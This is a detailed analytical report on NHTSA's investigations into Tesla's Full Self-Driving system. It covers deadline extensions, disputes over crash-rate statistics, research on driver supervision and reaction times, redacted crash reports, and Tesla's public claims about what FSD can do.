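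At that rate the review would take 28 working days, or between five and six weeks, so the five extra weeks Tesla requested were consistent with its figures. However, the rate depends on how many people Tesla assigned. If one record takes five minutes, 300 records take 25 hours, a day's work for about three full-time employees. Tesla called its allocation of resources "reasonable" but did not say how many reviewers it used.

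The search returned 8,313 records, but Tesla said many had nothing to do with a traffic violation, and nobody outside the company knows what share was relevant. The length of the next step depends on that share, because Tesla expected to prepare detailed answers for only about ten incidents a week. At that rate, the work would take about eight weeks if one record in 100 described a separate relevant incident (83 incidents), and about 42 weeks if one in 20 did (416 incidents).

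Tesla also objected that it had to answer two other NHTSA requests at the same time, and that three large requests in short succession were "unduly burdensome" and reduced the quality of its answers. The other two were NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of the audit of Tesla's late crash reports, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25010-01* (2025), about door handles that stopped working on some Model Y cars. NHTSA had sent the three letters over about ten weeks, but the answers were due within three weeks of one another, shortly after the winter holidays. The overlap supports a delay of some weeks, but it is a weaker reason for a large company to need months, particularly as one of the requests arose from Tesla's own late reporting.

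NHTSA granted three more extensions. In a February 20 memo, it gave Tesla until March 9 to convert vehicle data and video into readable files. Tesla expected to finish its list of relevant incidents that day, so it should have known by then how many it had found. It has not made the number public.

On March 4, NHTSA gave Tesla until April 13 to describe its tests and its changes to the software. According to the NHTSA memo, the two sides had agreed to limit these answers to FSD (Supervised), although the original request also covered FSD (Beta). The answers may therefore leave out much of what Tesla did about intersections at the time of the 2023 recall, which concerned FSD (Beta).

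The last published extension, granted on March 20, covers the crash-by-crash answer. Under the NHTSA memo, Tesla was to supply agreed data by March 27, written accounts of incidents without such data by April 3, supporting data by April 10 and, "if deemed necessary", further written accounts by April 17. The agreed data are not public, so it is unclear whether Tesla still had to give its view of the driver's chances in every crash.

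The total time allowed for a complete response grew from 47 days to 135. The eight weeks between February 20 and April 17 would have been enough for about 80 incidents at Tesla's stated pace. But the two sides had changed what Tesla had to provide, so the schedule does not show how many incidents Tesla found.

### The case since April 2026

A search in early December 2026 found no published answer from Tesla to the substantive questions, and no sign that the investigation had been upgraded or closed or had led to a recall. The latest dated account of the case's stage, the Sina article of September 2, describes it as still a preliminary evaluation.

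Tesla may have replied even though no answer has been published. NHTSA noted in the visibility case that a fully confidential reply has no public version, and Tesla sought permanent confidentiality for marked material in the door-handle case.

The preliminary evaluation has been open for 14 months. The visibility case took 17 months to reach an engineering analysis. NHTSA may not upgrade the traffic case, but at the same pace it would do so in March 2027.

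## The dispute over driver supervision, safety statistics and Tesla's public claims

In both investigations, Tesla argues that an attentive driver can correct FSD's mistakes, and that its crash figures show people are safer with FSD than without it. NHTSA is examining whether drivers can in fact correct those mistakes, and outside critics dispute the figures. Tesla's own publicity complicates both arguments because it sometimes shows drivers doing something other than watching the road.

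### Whether a driver can supervise FSD

Tesla makes its fullest case in *Article 39*, a set of data it prepared to win exemptions from European rules on driver assistance. Tesla argues that FSD should not be judged only on how well it drives, because the driver, the monitoring and the warnings are all part of the design. The car checks the driver's attention with a cabin camera and a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel. If the driver stops paying attention, the warnings escalate to an instruction to take over immediately. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows to a stop.

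Tesla also has data on how attentive its drivers are. FSD made 513 million lane changes in North America, and the monitoring system had warned the driver in the seven seconds before only 2.5 percent of them, or nearly 13 million. On highways, the company recorded a third as many signs of fatigue with FSD as in manually driven Teslas. These samples are large, but Tesla measures attention with the same system that is supposed to detect inattention. A driver who looks ahead while thinking about something else sets off no warning.

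Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD begin maneuvers regardless of what driver monitoring had detected, even while a warning was showing. Tesla argues that FSD has far fewer collisions during lane changes than people do. That may be true, but it is a reason to trust the system when the driver is inattentive. This fits awkwardly with Tesla's position in the US cases, where it relies on the driver to catch the system's errors.

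NHTSA agrees that the driver is responsible, but its concern is that even an attentive driver needs some sign of trouble, such as failing cameras or a stopped car about to run a red light. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA suggested that the drivers in all nine visibility crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they needed to prevent a collision. A general warning in the owner's manual would not have told them that at the time.

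Experiments give this concern some support. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten, Gustavsson and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. At the end of the drive, the car failed to react to a stationary car or a garbage bag in its path. Although reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of them (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to handle the obstacle.

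The result doesn't transfer directly to FSD. The drivers had seen half an hour of faultless automation, while many FSD owners have seen the system make mistakes and may be warier. Some people may also care less about hitting a bag than about hitting a car. But the experiment shows that a driver can keep their eyes forward and hands on the wheel, which are the usual checks of attention, and still not act.

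Reaction times also depend on the warning. Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers typically needed a few seconds to take over, and a car at 65 miles per hour covers about 285 feet in three seconds. They were quicker when the situation was urgent and when the car gave an audible or vibrating alert rather than a purely visual one, and slower when they were holding a device. Many of the studies tested automation that let drivers look away from the road, so people who are properly supervising FSD may react faster. The finding about audible alerts is relevant to Tesla's 2024 decision to remove the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert.

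NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research on how fast drivers react when FSD needs them, and how it recruited the participants. Recruitment matters because professional test drivers know what can go wrong. In Tesla's European tests, for instance, more than 90 percent of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before a lane change, but they were driving the company's engineering vehicles. NHTSA also wants to know how FSD keeps drivers engaged when the monitoring system is not alerting them, and which kinds of misuse Tesla considered during development.

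### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla's headline safety claim has changed. A Reuters (2026) investigation published on May 28 reported that company leaders spent much of 2025 saying FSD was ten times safer than human drivers, and that Tesla later gave the figure as seven on its website. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, published by the critical newsletter Motorhead (2026), reported that by November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions.

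Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's figures as of February 2026, which show 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. That count is large enough that chance alone would shift the rate by only about 7 percent in either direction. The dispute is over which collisions Tesla counts and what it compares them with.

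Tesla calculates the US average by dividing the total miles for all vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. But the company considers comparing Teslas using FSD with manually driven Teslas most valid. These cars are from the same fleet, and Tesla records their collisions in the same way. The table shows the company's 2025 North American data for Teslas using FSD on its newer "Hardware 4" computers and for manually driven Teslas with modern safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

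| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per mile with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 40–69% fewer (range for all road types) |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 69% fewer |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 50% fewer |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 40% fewer |

This is Tesla's best evidence, because it largely removes the advantage of driving a newer car and compares driving on the same type of road. However, a reduction of 40 to 69 percent means that people driving manually have between 1.7 and 3.2 times as many major collisions per mile, far below the seven or nine times in the headline claim. The benefit is smallest on local streets.

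Even these figures may partly reflect when people choose to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot adjust its fleet data for traffic, weather, time of day or difficulty of the situation, and that the results show an association without proving cause. If drivers switch FSD off in fog or at awkward junctions, more of the dangerous miles will be counted as manual driving.

Most of Reuters' objections concern the comparison with the US average. Tesla counts its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but counts other cars' crashes if a vehicle was towed, which happens in many milder collisions. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician who analyzed the data for Reuters, counted only airbag crashes for both groups and found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, rather than ten times. He cautioned that this did not make FSD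 three times safer, because the comparison still had other flaws. For example, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have better safety equipment.

Road type also matters, because cars crash less often per mile on highways. As an invented example, suppose a car has one crash every five million miles on highways and one every million miles elsewhere. A driver who does 63 percent of their miles on highways would have about 22 percent fewer crashes per mile than one who does 46 percent there, with no difference in skill or technology. Tesla publishes separate comparisons for highways and other roads, but federal data do not divide crashes the same way. Tesla therefore assumes that other cars' crashes split between the two road types in the same proportion as those of manually driven Teslas. It estimates the national rate of minor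 collisions in a similar way, so these extra comparisons add little independent evidence about how other cars perform.

Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. Manufacturers must report a crash to NHTSA if the system was on within the previous 30 seconds. If a driver takes control eight seconds before a crash, perhaps because FSD has put the car in a bad position, Tesla leaves that crash out of FSD's total. However, the 30-second window also includes crashes that had nothing to do with the system. Publishing figures for both windows would show how much the choice affects the total.

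Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated many of these points to NHTSA on June 16, 2026, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). They added that a severe crash can destroy the equipment a Tesla uses to report it, in which case the company receives no automatic report. This probably matters less when Tesla compares FSD with manual driving, since it can miss crashes of both kinds, than in the comparison with federal data, which come from police reports.

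Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it explains on its safety page that it chose tow-away crashes because it considers them the closest match in severity to the collisions it tracks. That is a weak reason if, as Reuters reports, the same federal data identify airbag crashes. Tesla also cites an NHTSA estimate that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the true US crash rate higher than the reported rate. This is a fair point about minor collisions but probably less so about crashes that require a tow truck.

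Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called Tesla's safety statistics misleading marketing. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, dismissed the company's November 2025 report as "marketing puffery". Tesla nevertheless presented its statistics to Swedish and Dutch regulators, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026 after an 18-month assessment, so the Dutch regulator had more evidence than a headline figure. But the regulator kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave the statistics.

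### Why incident counts need mileage

Tesla's critics can also mislead with numbers. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported that 236 Teslas using driver assistance crashed in July 2026, the most in any month. The total covers both Autopilot and FSD and includes four fatal crashes. It cannot show whether either system is becoming more dangerous, because it is not adjusted for how far the cars drove.

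Suppose that cars using a system crash 20 times in 20 million miles one year and 50 times in 100 million miles the next. Crashes have risen by 150 percent, but the crash rate has halved, from one per million miles to one per two million. A fivefold rise in mileage is realistic. According to Tesla's data, FSD mileage on its newer hardware rose about 4.5-fold between 2024 and 2025.

The same problem affects Motorhead's claim that crashes are rising faster than miles. By its count, Teslas using driver assistance had 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, judging by its percentages. The crash rate rose only if mileage grew by a smaller factor. The post also notes that the share of FSD driving done off highways rose from 36 percent in November 2025 to 42 percent in Tesla's October 2026 report. That shift could raise the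 average crash rate even if the software did not get worse on any kind of road.

Manufacturers do not have to include mileage in their crash reports. The senators asked NHTSA to require it, along with road type and operating conditions. The agency has described the reports as an early warning of possible defects rather than a way to compare companies. In both FSD investigations, though, it has asked Tesla for the mileage it needs to calculate rates.

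A good overall collision rate would not rule out a specific defect, because FSD could prevent many crashes by drowsy drivers and still have a dangerous fault at red lights. FSD drove about 1.9 billion miles on Tesla's newer hardware in North America in 2025. Suppose a hypothetical fault in handling traffic lights caused one major collision every 50 million miles. It would have caused about 38 collisions that year, but only about a tenth of all major collisions at Tesla's February rate of one every 5.3 million miles. Removing the fault would improve that rate only to one every 5.9 million miles.

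FSD's average safety matters when choosing a remedy. If FSD reduces crashes overall, disabling it until Tesla fixes a fault could lead to more deaths than leaving it on. That is a reason to choose a narrow repair, but it doesn't make a known fault acceptable.

The overall rate also depends on drivers, because it looks better whenever a driver stops FSD from causing a crash. Tesla can reasonably count those interventions as part of a supervised product's performance, but the rate cannot show how safe the car would be with a less attentive driver.

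### Late and redacted crash reports

Investigators need a full list of crashes as well as mileage. By the time NHTSA opened its audit of Tesla on August 19, 2025, it had found many reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. For most of them, the rules at the time required Tesla to report within one or five days of learning of the crash. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), the summary that opened the audit, cites 123 reports. Tesla had submitted many in a single batch and the rest over time.

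Tesla attributes the late reports to a data-collection fault that it says it has since fixed. This is plausible, because a company that fixed such a fault would probably then file a batch of late reports. However, the fix does not prove that Tesla found every crash it had missed.

One of the 123 reports on the audit's list, number 13781-7181, is also among the seven that NHTSA lists for the nine visibility crashes, so late filing affected at least one crash that NHTSA considers evidence of a possible defect. None of the 11 crash reports behind the red-light case is on the audit's list.

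The public can see much less of these reports than NHTSA can. Tesla redacts the description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was meant to operate on that road, claiming all three as confidential business information. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, reports that Tesla has withheld the description in 99.9 percent of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. However, a federal judge has accepted that Tesla's crash descriptions and software version data are confidential.

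Without those details, readers often cannot tell whether Autopilot or FSD was on. The Next Web describes two fatal crashes in October 2025, in Florida and Arizona, in which other vehicles struck Teslas stopped in freeway lanes. Tesla told NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was on in both. FSD stops the car if a driver ignores repeated warnings, so this safety feature might have left the cars there. A software error might also have stopped them, and the system might have been Autopilot. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further cases in November 2026 with the same uncertainty. Outsiders should not count such deaths as FSD deaths, though FSD may have been on.

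### Tesla's public claims

How people use FSD depends partly on what they think it can do. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements. Ten are posts from Tesla's X account, four are posts by Elon Musk, and one is from the company's website. The letter requires Tesla to say whether each statement matches what FSD is designed to do and what it has done in tests or on the road. Tesla must also say whether the statement implies more automation than the car has, and whether the company has revised or clarified the statement or plans to.

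Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" is the example closest to the visibility case. He was replying to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The timestamp encoded in his reply's identification number shows that he posted it in June 2025, eight months after NHTSA began investigating crashes in fog and glare. Tesla also wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", in response to a video that a driver had apparently filmed from inside the car.

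Other examples concern driver attention. When someone asked whether a new version of FSD allowed texting while driving, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video in which a driver makes and drinks an espresso, leans back out of reach of the steering wheel and says, "I think I can even take a nap".

Tesla's website warns that FSD features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous", but the same page carries the slogan "Drives for You". NHTSA included the slogan among its 15 examples and noted that the warning appears in smaller print at the bottom. At a shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said that Tesla would essentially allow drivers to text within a month or two, depending on its safety statistics. Six months later, Reuters reported that the company had not done so.

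Tesla has a reasonable defense of some of these statements. A car can drive through snow and still need supervision, so "can operate in all conditions" may be literally true. Most of the company's posts also include the word "Supervised", and drivers see warnings in the car. This defense is much weaker for the espresso video, which shows a driver who could not easily take over. It also does not address how people who read a confident post will act when they drive into fog months later.

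NHTSA has also asked Tesla for any research it has on whether owners' beliefs about FSD in poor visibility match what the system can do, and for a list of every activity the company considers acceptable while FSD is on. If the list includes drinking coffee or looking at a phone, Tesla must also provide its assessment of how that affects the driver's ability to step in.

NHTSA has asked about the 15 statements but has not found that any of them is false or caused a crash. It is interested in whether drivers are ready to intervene. When Reuters asked about Tesla's safety statistics, NHTSA referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles deceptive advertising. The commission declined to comment and has taken no enforcement action against Tesla.
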